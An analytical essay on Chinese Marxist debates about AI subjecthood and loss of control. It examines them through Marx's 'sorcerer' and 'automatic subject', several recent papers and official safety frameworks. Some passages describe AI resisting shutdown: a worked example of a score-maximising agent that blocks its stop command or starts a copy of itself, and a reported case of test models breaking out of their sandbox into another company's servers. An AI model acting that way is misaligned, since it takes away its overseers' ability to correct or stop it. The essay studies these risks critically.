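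The paper's answer depends on five forms of motion, from lowest to highest: mechanical, physical, chemical, biological and social. Higher forms include lower ones but differ from them in kind. Xiong Maosheng and colleagues then consider the objection that a complex enough machine might begin to think, since dialectical materialism teaches that enough quantitative change produces a qualitative change. They also knew of computers that could perform operations no one had directly laid down in advance. They accept that one form of matter can turn into another, but only under certain conditions, which they say a lifeless machine does not meet. The brain meets them because it is highly organised matter with a long biological evolution behind it.

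The paper never shows that those conditions are necessary. A long evolution explains how brains came to be so well organised, but a shorter route might organise something else just as well. Birds took millions of years to evolve flight, but people built aircraft much faster. The paper gives more attention to its opponents' motives, attributing the dream of replacing people with robots to capitalists' fear of strikes. That may have been true of some capitalists, but it has no bearing on computers.

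The political climate changed soon afterwards. From 1977, a large amount of foreign research on cybernetics and AI became available in China, according to the Chinese University of Hong Kong Library. In 1978 Chen Bu published *A Philosophical Inquiry into the Question of Artificial Intelligence*. Chen, as quoted by Yuan, describes AI as turning the subject's ability to know into an object, which people then come to know and simulate.

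Yuan uses the sentence to show that AI is a human product, which it does. But the sentence also presents the human ability to know as another natural process that people can study and copy, and sets no limit on how much of it they can copy. A materialist has little reason to object to this. Chen's sentence therefore differs considerably from Xiong's paper, even though both authors regard machines as simulations of thought.

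Philosophers stayed involved in AI. The Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, founded in 1981, spent years under the Academy's Institute of Philosophy rather than a scientific body. By 2018 the discussion had become much more pessimistic, and Zhao was warning that AI might end humanity, or at least human history.

Some Chinese philosophers now accept the conclusion that Xiong's paper rejected. Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun (2023), in the same journal that published Yuan, argue that AI could have features of consciousness. They use *functionalism*, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role. Pain, for example, would be whatever is caused by injury and causes avoidance. Different materials could then play the same role, just as brass wheels and silicon chips can both do sums. Functionalism may be wrong, but it is compatible with materialism. Wang and Ma also contrast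 a society with one kind of intelligence and a society with several, and use game theory to argue that the second could live in harmony.

### Social labour does the work

Lan and Shu (2024), in *The breakthrough of philosophy of mind*, present both lines of thought. As materialists, they call consciousness a function of the human brain and explain it by the interaction of many regions that process information. That account does not rule out a conscious machine with a similar architecture, but Lan and Shu do, on the grounds that AI's behaviour "is not practical". They argue that AI has no free will, can only act within established rules, and forms no social relations of its own. They quote Marx's statement that the human essence is the sum of social relations.

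These authors exclude AI because they hold that thinking beings come into existence through social labour, and that machines take part in social labour only as things people use. Their objection does not depend on what AI is made of. Marxists can make a good case that thinking beings come into existence through social labour. A child who grew up without other people would have no language and very little of what we call a mind, and psychologists with no interest in Marx would agree.

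The second half of the argument depends on what "taking part" means. If only human beings can take part in social labour, the argument is valid, but we learn nothing about machines from it beyond what we put into the definition. If taking part means communicating with others, dividing up a task, using tools and adjusting to other people's rules, we can observe whether AI agents do it. AI agents that write software together can do at least the first three, though they don't depend on the work for their living.

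Language makes the boundary harder to draw. Marx and Engels called language "practical consciousness", because people developed it to deal with each other. A language model has learned from an enormous record of those dealings. One can answer that the model has the products of social practice but has never taken part in it, like someone who has read every book about carpentry but never held a saw. This answer is reasonable for a model that only writes text, but weaker for a robot or for an agent that runs experiments and reads the results.

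Cheng and Chen (2022), two philosophers at the school of Marxism at Northeastern University in Shenyang, take the social premise in the opposite direction. In *The Moral Practice of Artificial Intelligence Agents*, they propose to judge an AI agent's moral role by its interactions, because they think neither looking for an inner mind nor watching its outward behaviour can settle the question. They say an agent gradually realises its moral potential in dealings with people, social rules, ordinary objects, technical standards and other agents. If social relations made human beings what they are, it is not absurd to think that they might shape a machine too. Cheng and Chen call what such agents do "moral practice", though Yuan reserves the word "practice" for humans.

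### From tool to agent

The most developed Chinese case against calling AI a tool is *Reflections on the Continuity Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (Yang Qingfeng, 2025), published in *Social Sciences in China*. Yang, a philosopher of technology at Fudan University, argues against the popular view that narrow AI grows smoothly into general AI and then superintelligence while remaining a tool that keeps improving. Yang compares the real development to a rock that has cracked but not yet split. The first crack runs between tools and agents. The second opens when an agent becomes a knower in its own right, with knowledge that does not come from human bodily experience. The third concerns existence, because people would have to live alongside a new kind of being.

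Yang points out that the statement that AI is an assistant and humans are in charge is a claim about how things ought to be, though many people read it as a description of how things are. The same point applies to Yang Jianlei, who writes that the AI humanity really wants is a system that extends human abilities and the will of society, not another mind. Perhaps that is what humanity wants, but wanting such a system doesn't ensure that we get one.

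The evidence for the crack between tool and agent is weaker. Yang relies on RT-2, a model that Google DeepMind built to control robots. It could work out which of several objects would serve as a makeshift hammer without being trained on that task. Yang reads this as a degree of subjecthood and a step towards machine consciousness. RT-2's ability to choose a tool is a good case against Yuan, who gives behaviour too little weight. But it shows that a model can apply what it learned from the internet to a new situation. Whether the model is conscious is a separate question, as Jiang insists, so Yang infers too much from its behaviour.

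Yang Qingfeng proposes a more promising test, which is whether a thing reacts to being discarded. A hammer does not react when someone throws it away, and nobody owes it an explanation. An agent that learned people were about to switch it off might freeze, copy itself elsewhere or try to talk them out of it. Such behaviour would show that "tool" was no longer a useful description of the agent, though not that the agent wanted to live. Yang presents this as speculation about possible futures, not as proof that superintelligence can exist. The speculation becomes rather wild when Yang suggests that people might have to trust a superintelligence unconditionally, as Abraham trusted God.

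Others place AI between tool and subject. Luo Ao and Li Tao (2026), in the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature*, describe AI as an intermediary with moral significance and want an ethics of responsibility that is not centred on humans alone. Wang Xingfu (2025), also at Fudan, describes the AI age by two measures, the depth of cooperation between people and machines and the autonomy of AI, so autonomy can grow by degrees. Wang Yaqi (2026), from a school of Marxism in Shandong, still calls AI an artefact in essence, but proposes that people and machines develop shared empathy.

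Yang Qingfeng's other paper, *Intelligent Enhancement Tools and the construction of New Production Relations* (2025), applies the distinction to Marxist economics. Yang argues that relations of production remain relations between people if AI is mainly a tool, but that these relations must change if AI is an agent. The worker becomes a hybrid of human and machine, the thing worked on shifts from the material to the virtual, and tools either merge with the human subject or replace it. Liu Zhibiao had already listed relations between machines among the relations of production. Yang improves on this claim by making it depend on whether AI is an agent.

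But it isn't clear that agency alone would have this effect. Software already directs the work of couriers, but it owns nothing and receives no share of the product. Marx compared managers and foremen, who command in the name of capital, to the officers and sergeants of an army. Those managers were full human subjects, and the factory was still capitalist. An AI agent that runs a warehouse for its owner is in the same position, whether or not it is a subject.

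Relations of production would change if agents could own property, keep an income, or direct work for purposes other than their owners'. Chinese law does not recognise software as a person, so agents cannot own property or keep an income. But legally classing agents as tools cannot by itself stop them from directing work for other purposes.

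## If AI is not a subject, can it still escape control?

Two Chinese Marxists who deny that AI can be a subject also say that people will be able to control it. In the 2022 paper that presents AI as a "new confirmation" of the human essence, Wang Shuixing writes that if people can create AI, they can certainly create institutions suited to governing it. Wang Weiguang, a former president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, published a similar argument in *Marxist Philosophy* (2026, no. 4), based on talks to two philosophy meetings. The abstract, translated by David Cowhig in *Limitations of AI 'Intelligence' and Marxist Philosophy* (2026), ends with the claim that humanity can create AI and "will surely also be capable of controlling it".

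### From "not a subject" to "controllable"

Both authors rely on versions of the practice criterion. In Wang Weiguang's version, human thought is social, grounded in practice, historical, passed on through culture and aware of itself as a subject, and AI has none of these features.

There are two arguments that AI will stay under human control because it is not a subject. One is that only a subject has purposes of its own, so AI has no reason to escape. The other is that AI is a human product, and people can govern whatever they produce. The first is about AI and the second is about people, so they need separate tests.

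Wang Weiguang makes the promise harder to keep by conceding that AI can greatly surpass human thought and replace more and more of it. In the abstract, Wang adds only that AI will have difficulty replacing human thought completely, because human thought keeps developing too. A farmer can control a much stronger ox because the farmer is cleverer. If AI becomes cleverer than we are, we will need some other advantage over it, such as holding the power switch or having other AI systems check its work. Wang also writes in the abstract that social systems constrain how AI develops, so Wang may expect the social system to supply that advantage, but it can do so only if people notice what needs constraining.

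Wang Shuixing also argues that AI will not end history, because history as a whole moves forward. On this basis the paper dismisses the "singularity" (the point at which AI improves itself beyond human understanding), the end of humanity, a "useless class" and "absolute unemployment" as seriously "counterfactual" risks, with a footnote to the British sociologist Anthony Giddens. But in *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), Giddens called the gravest risks counterfactual because nobody can demonstrate them until the disaster has happened. He thought this made people numb to such risks, and he didn't mean that the risks were small. His argument is a reason for precautions, so it is odd to cite it in support of confidence.

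Marx and Engels didn't promise that history always moves forward either. Near the start of the *Communist Manifesto* (1848), they wrote that past class struggles had ended in the revolutionary remaking of society or in the "common ruin" of the classes involved.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Wang Shuixing is less confident. Wang quotes Marx's remark that people are not free to choose their productive forces, and concedes that relying too heavily on immature AI could have severe and unpredictable consequences. A footnote quotes the American computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who worries that people will give AI too much autonomy before they understand its limits. If people can do that, "certainly" is too strong, because institutions may come too late.

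### Escape without a will

A system can escape control without wanting to. Suppose a company's AI agent scores one point for each of 100 orders it processes, and chooses the plan with the highest expected score. There is a 20% chance that staff will stop it halfway, perhaps because they have found a mistake. If the agent doesn't interfere, its expected score is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90. If it first blocks the stop command, which takes as long as processing two orders, it scores 98. It blocks the command because 98 is higher than 90, not because it fears being switched off or resents the staff.

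The obvious fix is to penalize the agent for blocking the command. With a 20-point penalty, the second plan scores 78 and the agent doesn't block the command. But the designers then have to specify everything that counts as blocking, and the agent may find something they left out, such as starting a second copy of itself. They could instead reward the agent for stopping when told to. If they set that reward too high, though, the agent would score highest by provoking the staff into stopping it.

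The first argument therefore fails, because an AI system can resist correction without having purposes of its own. A badly specified purpose given to it by someone else is enough. Whether today's agents would behave like the one in the example depends on how developers train them, and deciding whether they are subjects doesn't help us predict this.

A commentary on *Qiushi*'s website accepts this. *Who Should Take the Blame for AI's Possible Loss of Control?* (Zhong Yan, 2026) responds to an incident in July in which AI models that the American company OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into another company's servers. Zhong compares them to an examinee who bursts out of the exam room and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers. Zhong reports OpenAI's explanation that the models were too narrowly focused on their goal, and retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's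 thought experiment about an AI system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The system bears nobody ill will, but it removes whatever obstructs its task and uses up more and more of the world's materials, land and energy until it has ruined the planet.

Zhong also raises a practical risk that the papers on subjecthood mostly miss. An AI system may do something unsafe even if every sentence in a conversation with it is safe, because it can combine hundreds or thousands of small operations in a way its designers never thought of. Someone who approved each operation separately could miss that together they amounted to a break-in. Zhong therefore wants clear limits on what agents may decide and records that let people trace what the agents did.

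Zhong also reports the sceptics' view. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of a complete loss of control at 10% to 20%, while Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks people who expect AI to take over are projecting human behaviour onto machines. LeCun's objection is effective against stories in which AI craves power, but not against the example of the order-processing agent, which has no desires. Zhong concludes that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk, and in November *Qiushi* itself published a stronger warning.

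The title of Zhong's paper asks who is to blame, and Zhong partly blames the United States, arguing that its market-led policy pays too little attention to safety. Zhong also criticises the European Union for regulating so strictly that it holds back innovation. The charge against the United States has some merit, because a company in a race has less time to check its test environment. But the accident Zhong describes needed only a narrow goal, a capable model and a gap in the isolation, all of which could also be present in a state laboratory. Supporting the charge would require evidence that laboratories under tighter rules have fewer such accidents, and a single incident can't provide it.

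### Making and governing

The second argument, that people can govern what they make, has counterexamples. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a student at Cornell University, released a small program he had written that copied itself from one computer to another. He meant it to spread quietly, but it copied itself far too often and overloaded thousands of machines within hours. Morris wanted to stop it, and a friend sent out instructions for doing so, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late to help.

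Wang Shuixing could reply that people did regain control, since specialists took apart copies of the program and cleared it from the network within days. But the program was short and never changed its methods, and most of the world didn't yet depend on the network. People who lose control of an advanced AI system may have neither advantage.

Wang Shuixing seems to assume that AI is as limited as Morris's program, and quotes a Chinese book's statement that AI creates nothing new and only does what people already know how to do. Ada Lovelace wrote almost the same thing in 1843 about Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, and it was true of a machine that follows written steps. But nobody writes the steps that a large language model follows, and the engineers who train it only partly understand how it works. In *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm Facing the Dilemma of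 Reverse Value Alignment*, Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue (2026) complain that people admit AI is a black box and yet believe they control it completely.

The better Marxist argument for control comes from Engels. In *Anti-Dühring* (1878), he compared social forces to electricity, which destroys as lightning but serves people in the telegraph once they understand it. He expected the productive forces to turn from demonic masters into willing servants once the producers understood them and ran them collectively. For Engels, then, control depends on understanding as well as ownership. A Marxist can therefore say that people will control AI once they understand it, but Engels gives no reason to think they will understand it before it becomes dangerous.

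In the 1876 essay from which Yuan takes the claim that labour created man, Engels also warned that each victory over nature has unforeseen later effects that often cancel the first ones. People in Mesopotamia and Greece cleared forests for farmland without imagining that they were ruining the land by removing the trees that kept it moist. Xi Jinping has quoted this warning when discussing the environment. It applies just as well to AI, because something does not have to be a subject for human use of it to have unforeseen effects.

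Xiao Feng, in *The Multiple Implications of Capital's View of Machinery for Understanding the Application of AI*, compares today's worries about AI to the earlier fear of machines and looks to social institutions for the solution. The comparison works well for unemployment. It is less helpful for control, because the worry there is that AI could prevent people from shutting it down, which a steam-powered spinning mule could not do.

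### The sorcerer and the "automatic subject"

Marx described human products that escaped human control. In the *Communist Manifesto*, he and Engels compared bourgeois society to a sorcerer who can no longer control the powers he has called up from the underworld. The image recalls Goethe's ballad about an apprentice who enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. The old sorcerer then comes home and restores order. In Marx and Engels's version, the sorcerer himself loses control, so no one is left who can restore order.

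The powers Marx and Engels meant were the productive forces, and their evidence was the trade crisis, when factories closed and people went hungry because society had produced more than it could sell. People had built every factory and founded every bank, but none of them wanted the crisis. Marx and Engels had made the point more generally in *The German Ideology*, where they wrote that what people produce together becomes a power above them, "growing out of our control, thwarting our expectations".

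*Capital* goes further and calls value an "automatic subject". An owner might spend £100 on cotton and labour, sell the yarn for £110, then spend that £110 in the same way and get back £121. The value changes from money into cotton and labour, then yarn, then money again, and grows each time round. The first English translation (1887) said only that value takes on "an automatically active character", but the standard Chinese edition uses 主体 (subject), the word that Chinese authors refuse to apply to AI.

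Marx thought value could rule people without having a mind. It has no needs or self-awareness, so it would fail Yuan's test, just as a chatbot does. It rules people through the combined effect of their choices. An owner who stops reinvesting loses out to rivals who continue, and a worker who refuses to take part goes without wages, so both serve the growth of value, whatever they would prefer. In 1844 Marx had held that only another human being could be the alien power over a person. By 1867 he was describing a power that isn't a person, although capitalists profit from it.

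Capital differs from AI in that value acts only through people, so people could end its rule by organising production differently, as Marx wanted. A program would keep running even if everyone changed their minds about it, until somebody switched off its servers. But an AI system usually has an operator who can do that, and capital has never had one. The comparison shows that something can have power over people without being a subject, but not how likely AI is to gain such power.

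The two may also combine. Li Dehao, who runs a digital industry institute in Guangdong, told the overseas edition of the *People's Daily* in July 2026 that some businesses now give AI agents long-term goals, such as operating on their own and continually generating income. Such an agent would accumulate money for its owner as Marx's capitalist does for capital, but would never want to spend it. The owner could still change the goal if they could find everything the agent had started.

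### Who applies these passages to AI?

Wang Shuixing, Zhong Yan, Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue, Wang Yaqi and Wang Xingfu all discuss the danger that AI will dominate people or escape their control. None of them quotes the passages on the sorcerer or the automatic subject.

Wang Yaqi comes close to saying that machines can escape control. The paper quotes Marx's statements that science confronts labour as an alien, hostile and ruling power, and that the machine is an "iron man" set against the man of flesh and blood, and it says that machines gained the position of subject by controlling workers. But it also holds that capital gave the machine its soul, so the machine always rules on somebody's behalf. On the fear that AI will escape, the paper sets these passages aside, because Marx judged machines by their economic and class character. It relies instead on regulation, ethical review and efforts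 to give AI human values.

Wang Yaqi's worst case is an AI system that becomes aware of itself while carrying out orders and then comes to control people. Wang shares a premise with writers who are confident that AI will stay under control, since they all expect the danger to begin when AI becomes something like a subject. Marx's account of capital as an "automatic subject" would give Wang a reason to worry before then, because capital dominates people without being conscious.

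Wang Xingfu uses a similar passage from 1857, in which Marx wrote that one kind of production dominates the rest in every society, like an "ether" that determines how much everything weighs. Wang Xingfu calls AI the ether of our time. Marx goes on to say a few lines later that capital is the dominating power in bourgeois society, so Wang Xingfu has in effect put AI in capital's place.

Education may be one reason the two passages are missing, though any account is partly guesswork because authors seldom explain what they leave out. The Soviet textbooks that Zhu and Gao describe based Marx's theory of machines on other passages, so a student taught that way would probably know the sorcerer only as an image of economic crises.

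A strict Marxist who agrees with Liu Fangxi that AI's power is social might object that calling AI an automatic subject repeats the illusion Marx was exposing. But the sorcerer's powers were social too, and he still could not control them. Another objection is that both passages are about capitalist society. Liu Haijun writes that under capitalism competition over AI leaves humanity enslaved by things, which is very close to Marx's idea, but expects public ownership to end this enslavement.

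In the *Manifesto*, the sorcerer's loss of control is also more hopeful than the image suggests, because the forces that escape bourgeois control will bring down bourgeois society. Wang Shuixing describes AI in the same way, as something that will end wage labour and the capitalist class, not humanity. If it is welcome that a power's current owners can't control it, it is easy to forget to ask whether the next owners will be able to.

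### When people adapt to the machine

Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue, of Southeast University in Nanjing, describe a loss of control in which nothing breaks out of anywhere. Developers use the term *value alignment* for getting AI to act in accordance with human values. Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue argue that values can also flow the other way, from AI to people, and call this "reverse value alignment". They expect it to happen in three stages:

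- Deception. A model learns to give answers that pass the tests, and companies market products as ethical without having checked them. People can't see inside the model and are in a hurry to use it, so they assume that it shares their values.
- Surrender. People start to phrase their questions, and then their thoughts, to suit the machine, and consult it on moral matters. The authors compare them to the master in Hegel's philosophy who comes to depend on his slave.
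- Reverse colonisation. People neglect whatever can't be calculated and treat AI's way of thinking as the standard. The authors call this "AI fetishism", which echoes Marx's term for treating relations between people as if they were powers of things.

They add that AI may not even initiate any of this. People bring it about themselves by trying to stay ahead with the technology. They don't quote Marx on capital, but they describe much the same thing as he did, a domination that no one set out to establish.

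Suppose a port uses AI to schedule its ships and cranes for ten years, and the planners who did this work retire. The off switch still works, but using it would close the port. People have lost control in practice, even though the system has always followed its instructions. Wang Shuixing's remark about relying too heavily on immature AI concerns the same danger, but a mature and reliable system would make people dependent even faster.

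The evidence for the three stages is uneven. Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers gave models extra training on insecure code. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which shows that alignment can be fragile. For the later stages, Sun and Wang rely on philosophers and everyday observation. Researchers could test these stages by following heavy AI users and non-users for several years to see whether the heavy users' moral judgements move towards the model's.

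Their remedy is to treat people and AI as two subjects, at least in principle, since they accept that AI is only a "quasi-subject" today. Society would supervise AI and even punish it. They don't explain how to punish software, and the owner would presumably pay any fine. They also want to limit each model's lifespan, abilities, resources and influence. To limit lifespan, they propose a decay function, a rule that steadily reduces what a model can do. For example, if a model's computing allowance halved every six months, it would have a sixteenth left after two years.

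These limits are the most useful part of the proposal, because they would work whether or not AI is a subject. They do fit poorly with the idea that the two subjects are equal, since one sets the date on which the other stops working. The limits would fail if a model copied itself elsewhere or, as seems more likely at present, if its owner extended its life because it was still making money.

### Wang Xingfu's case for setting limits

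Wang Xingfu, a philosopher at Fudan, accepts that AI could destroy or enslave humanity. At a round table on DeepSeek in February 2025, he followed Hinton in saying that people invented AI but don't really know how its intelligence arises, and that it might one day rewrite their instructions. Hinton compares humanity's position to raising a tiger cub and having to make sure it can't kill you once it grows up. Yang Jianlei, by contrast, describes the panic about machines replacing people as a fog that could lead to strategic misjudgements.

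Wang Xingfu also says that human brains have hardly changed in ten thousand years, while AI models keep improving. This is a problem for Wang Weiguang, whose argument relies on human thought continuing to develop. Wang Weiguang could answer that writing and science have let people learn a great deal with those same brains, but AI can use writing and science too.

Wang Shuixing and Wang Xingfu both argue from the course of history, but they draw opposite conclusions from historical materialism. Wang Shuixing takes it to guarantee that history moves forward. Wang Xingfu turns to the German critic Walter Benjamin, who rejected the idea of endless progress in a straight line and thought a true historical materialist should be ready to bring time to a stop. Marx had called revolutions the locomotives of history, and Benjamin suggested that they might instead be the passengers reaching for the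 emergency brake. Wang Xingfu concludes that if God has set no limit to the evolution of AI, people must set one, and he doubts whether general AI is worth pursuing at all.

Limiting AI is a clear alternative to trusting that people can govern whatever they make, but Wang Xingfu doesn't say who would set the limit or enforce it. Wang doubts that aligning AI would be politically secure even if it were technically possible, because people can't agree on how to develop it. In the same talk, Wang praises DeepSeek for publishing its models so that anyone can install and adapt them. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, so a limit agreed later would not reach those copies.

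## Do Marxist premises explain why some Chinese writers discount loss of control?

Yuan Wei, Wang Shuixing and Wang Weiguang all deny that AI can be a subject, and all three expect people to stay in control of it. Their Marxism is a plausible explanation, but their papers would read much the same if they had become confident for other reasons and looked for a premise afterwards. A better test is to compare the three with writers who share the premise but fear loss of control, and with writers who dismiss the danger without relying on Marx.

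### Ten texts

Several Chinese authors take loss of control seriously. Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, plans for an AI "Chernobyl accident" in *From Second-Order Control to Fourth-Order Avoidance*. In *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of Superintelligence*, Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) expect a superintelligence to be a new kind of subject. In *How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) thinks the most capable AI models already show signs of escaping human constraint.

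| Text | Venue | Can AI be a subject? | Can people lose control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan Wei, 2021 | Academic journal | No | No, the remaining risks are small |
| Wang Shuixing, 2022 | *Studies on Marxism* | No | No, people can govern what they create |
| Wang Xingfu, 2025 | Round table on DeepSeek | Its autonomy can grow by degrees | Yes |
| Weng, 2025 | Academic journal | No position in the abstract | Yes, so plan for the worst case |
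| Wang Weiguang, 2026 | *Marxist Philosophy* | No | No |
| Wang Yaqi, 2026 | Academic paper from a school of Marxism | No, it is an artefact in essence | Yes, if it becomes aware of itself |
| Yang and colleagues, 2026 | Fudan University report | Yes, once it is superintelligent | Yes |
| Zhong Yan, 2026 | *Qiushi* website | Beside the point | Yes |
| Zhou Guoping, 2026 | *Qiushi*, no. 22 | No | Not discussed |
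| Qing Yuan, 2026 | *Qiushi*, no. 22 | Not discussed | Yes, and there are signs already |

This selection shows the range of opinion, but we can't use it to estimate how common each view is. The writers also work in different fields. Weng, for example, studies security policy and law and isn't trying to develop Marx's theory of machines.

Five of the ten deny that AI is a subject. Three of those five rule out loss of control, and none of the other five do. We would expect this pattern if denying that AI is a subject made writers more confident that people will stay in control. But Wang Yaqi, who works in a school of Marxism, accepts the premise and still fears that AI could come to control people, so the premise doesn't always lead to that confidence. It may instead affect which danger a writer looks for, since Wang Yaqi's worst case begins with AI becoming self-aware.

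Yang and colleagues use Marx's categories to reach nearly the opposite view from Yuan's. They write that AI is beginning to act as a new subject that restructures the productive forces and the relations of production. They call the view that AI is a tool short-termist and harmful, because it leads people to overlook risks that ordinary tools don't have. They also describe this view as popular in everyday life, which suggests its origins are much broader than Marxist theory.

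### Two essays in one issue of *Qiushi*

Zhou Guoping's and Qing Yuan's essays are useful to compare because both appeared in the 16 November 2026 issue of *Qiushi*, under the heading "Focus on AI". They had the same editors and readers, and were written under the same Party line.

Zhou asks whether AI is a machine that people made or a new species that nature created through human hands, and concludes that it is a machine. Zhou considers two theories of consciousness. In the first, consciousness comes from particular biological structures that evolved, so silicon can't have it. In the second, any system with sufficiently complex algorithms and enough computing power might be conscious. Zhou leans towards the first and adds that AI has shown no clear sign of consciousness so far. This argument is not especially Marxist. It doesn't use the idea of social labour, which Yuan relies on, and Zhou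 mentions Marx only at the end, in the passage on free time.

Zhou also argues that everything AI does is "data plus computation", and that people supply both, so AI can organise everything we know about relativity only because Einstein came up with the theory first. Zhou believes that an AI in Galileo's time would have insisted that the sun goes round the earth and found Galileo guilty. That is quite plausible for a model trained to repeat the books of 1633, but less plausible as a limit on AI in general. AI systems now solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, and they couldn't do that by repeating the consensus.

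Qing Yuan's essay, which doesn't discuss consciousness, opens by praising AI for giving rise to new quality productive forces. It then describes AI as a technology that can improve itself, so what regulators have to control is always changing. Qing writes that advanced agents already show complex signs of continuing self-evolution, and that traditional assessment methods can't predict the limits of their abilities. The essay warns of forged recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Its most serious warning is that during an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly makes itself more capable, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and could even threaten human survival.

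The editors evidently meant to print this. On 27 November *Qiushi*'s website republished the first part of the essay with the warning unchanged. It is still a signed essay and not Party policy. (The magazine gives Zhou's post at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences but no affiliation for Qing Yuan, which may be a pen name.)

Qing Yuan's remedies are much milder than the diagnosis. Qing Yuan calls for red lines, early warning and emergency response, but because rival powers won't agree on everything soon, recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief. Cooperation on these might build trust, but it wouldn't restrain a frontier model in the meantime.

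The two essays don't contradict each other, because a machine could escape control without being conscious. They show that official Marxism and *Qiushi*'s editors allow a writer to predict a threat to human survival, but they are weaker evidence of why an individual author dismisses such a threat. Zhou was writing about education and what makes a life worthwhile, and Qing Yuan about international governance, so the difference in subject alone could explain why only one of them mentions loss of control.

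### The warnings grew while the doctrine stayed the same

Marxist premises can't by themselves explain why official warnings about loss of control became more prominent between roughly 2021 and 2026, because the premises didn't change over that period. Yuan's account of practice in 2021 and Wang Weiguang's in 2026 are very similar, and both draw on the same official philosophy.

In September 2024 the government standards committee TC260 published the first of two safety frameworks. *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* warns that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try "to seize control from humans". This is the last risk on its list, under "ethical risks". The entry just before it uses Marxist vocabulary, warning of great changes in "production tools and relations". The framework's principles include giving priority to innovation, but also making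 the prevention of risks the "starting point and ultimate goal".

The second version followed in September 2025. According to China Daily (2025), it said that AI was changing "the forces and relations of production" and weakening the value of labour, and that nobody could rule out sudden "leaps" in intelligence, after which AI might compete with humanity for control. The danger it described was much the same as in 2024, and the main additions were suggestions for dealing with it.

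Sheehan and Singer (2025) describe these additions in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. A new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with loss of control and says that people must keep the final decision at critical stages. For extreme situations, the drafters proposed "circuit breakers" and "one-click control", ways of stopping a system quickly. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first version of the framework to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual. The second version includes a way for developers to return to an earlier model if a new one goes wrong.

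Neither framework is binding. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that catastrophic risk entered Chinese policy through such documents rather than through regulation. It also cites a survey in which Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety group, found that only three of thirteen Chinese AI developers had published the results of their risk evaluations.

Officials have also acted on concerns about loss of control. In February 2026, a think tank under China's industry ministry added a "frontier safety" category to its tests of AI models, covering self-awareness, deception and loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The think tank would have little reason to test for loss of control if doctrine had already ruled it out.

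At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping asked how people should get along with thinking machines, and said that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity" and must always be under human control (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). Near the end, the Chinese text says that measures against loss of control should keep up with the technology. The standard English version, quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), says that we must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

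MIRI, an American institute that campaigns for international limits on AI, reads this as a warning that AI could escape human control. That's a fair inference, since measures against loss of control would be unnecessary if it were impossible, but Xi didn't explain how it might happen or how likely it was. He also put development first in his list of four points and risk second.

When Xi calls AI a "tool", he is saying what it should be, which is compatible with fearing that it might turn out otherwise. Yang Jianlei and Wang Weiguang use similar language to say what AI is. Xi also spoke of machines thinking, which is harder to reconcile with their view. Two days after the speech, Xinhua's reporters published a commentary that put quotation marks around the idea that machines "think autonomously", which Xi had not done. They may have wanted to avoid endorsing it. Qing Yuan repeated Xi's phrase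 in November without quotation marks.

This comparison has a weakness, because standards experts and leaders' speechwriters produced the warnings, while professors of Marxism wrote most of the confident papers. The state's warnings show that official Marxism doesn't prevent the government from worrying about loss of control, but the doctrine could still affect the professors, whose job is to apply it. In a 2026 paper, published well after both frameworks, Wang Weiguang still expects people to control whatever they create.

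### Marxists outside China

If Marxist premises were enough to make people discount loss of control, Marxists outside China, who have no Party line on AI to follow, should discount it too. Two essays from the autumn of 2026 offer conflicting evidence on whether they do.

Sebastian Wittekindt writes for the Revolutionary Communist International, a Trotskyist organisation. *Is AI going to kill us all?* (Wittekindt, 2026) responds to a former researcher at the American company Anthropic who had warned on television about an intelligence explosion. Wittekindt says that self-improving AI remains impossible with today's technology because several bottlenecks limit how fast AI can advance, and calls the idea of an intelligence explosion a philosophical misconception about how AI works.

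Wittekindt starts from the finding that models improve steadily as developers increase their size and training data. AI companies have therefore gathered every book, forum post and line of code they could find, and the models' abilities come from humanity's collective knowledge. Wittekindt calls the models our "collective, historical labour", which a few monopolies have taken and now sell back to us.

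This argument closely resembles the one in the Chinese papers that call AI objectified labour, and it has the same gap, because knowing where a model's abilities came from doesn't establish what the model can do. Wittekindt's argument about bottlenecks is better because it could turn out to be right or wrong. A shortage of chips, for instance, might slow an AI that was trying to improve itself.

Wittekindt doesn't work for a Chinese university and has no reason to promote Chinese industry, so the essay suggests that a Marxist could dismiss an intelligence explosion for reasons other than Chinese politics.

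Nicolas Villarreal reaches the other conclusion in *Marxism in the Age of AI* (2026), published by the American socialist magazine *Cosmonaut*. Villarreal argues that current technology is on track for artificial general intelligence (AGI), "with all the associated risks", and expects machines as broadly capable as people by 2040. The evidence includes mathematical problems that AI has solved after people had failed for decades, and agents that have broken into real computer systems. Villarreal concedes that the agents mostly combined familiar techniques, but points out that machines couldn't do this a year earlier.

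Villarreal complains that left-wing publications have mostly dismissed AGI as marketing or as the hysteria of online cults. The main example is an editorial in the American magazine *n+1*, which relies on the linguist Emily Bender's description of language models as "stochastic parrots". People can accept that description without being Marxists. Many people on the left distrust technology companies, and they could doubt the companies' warnings about dangerous AI for the same reason they doubt the advertising.

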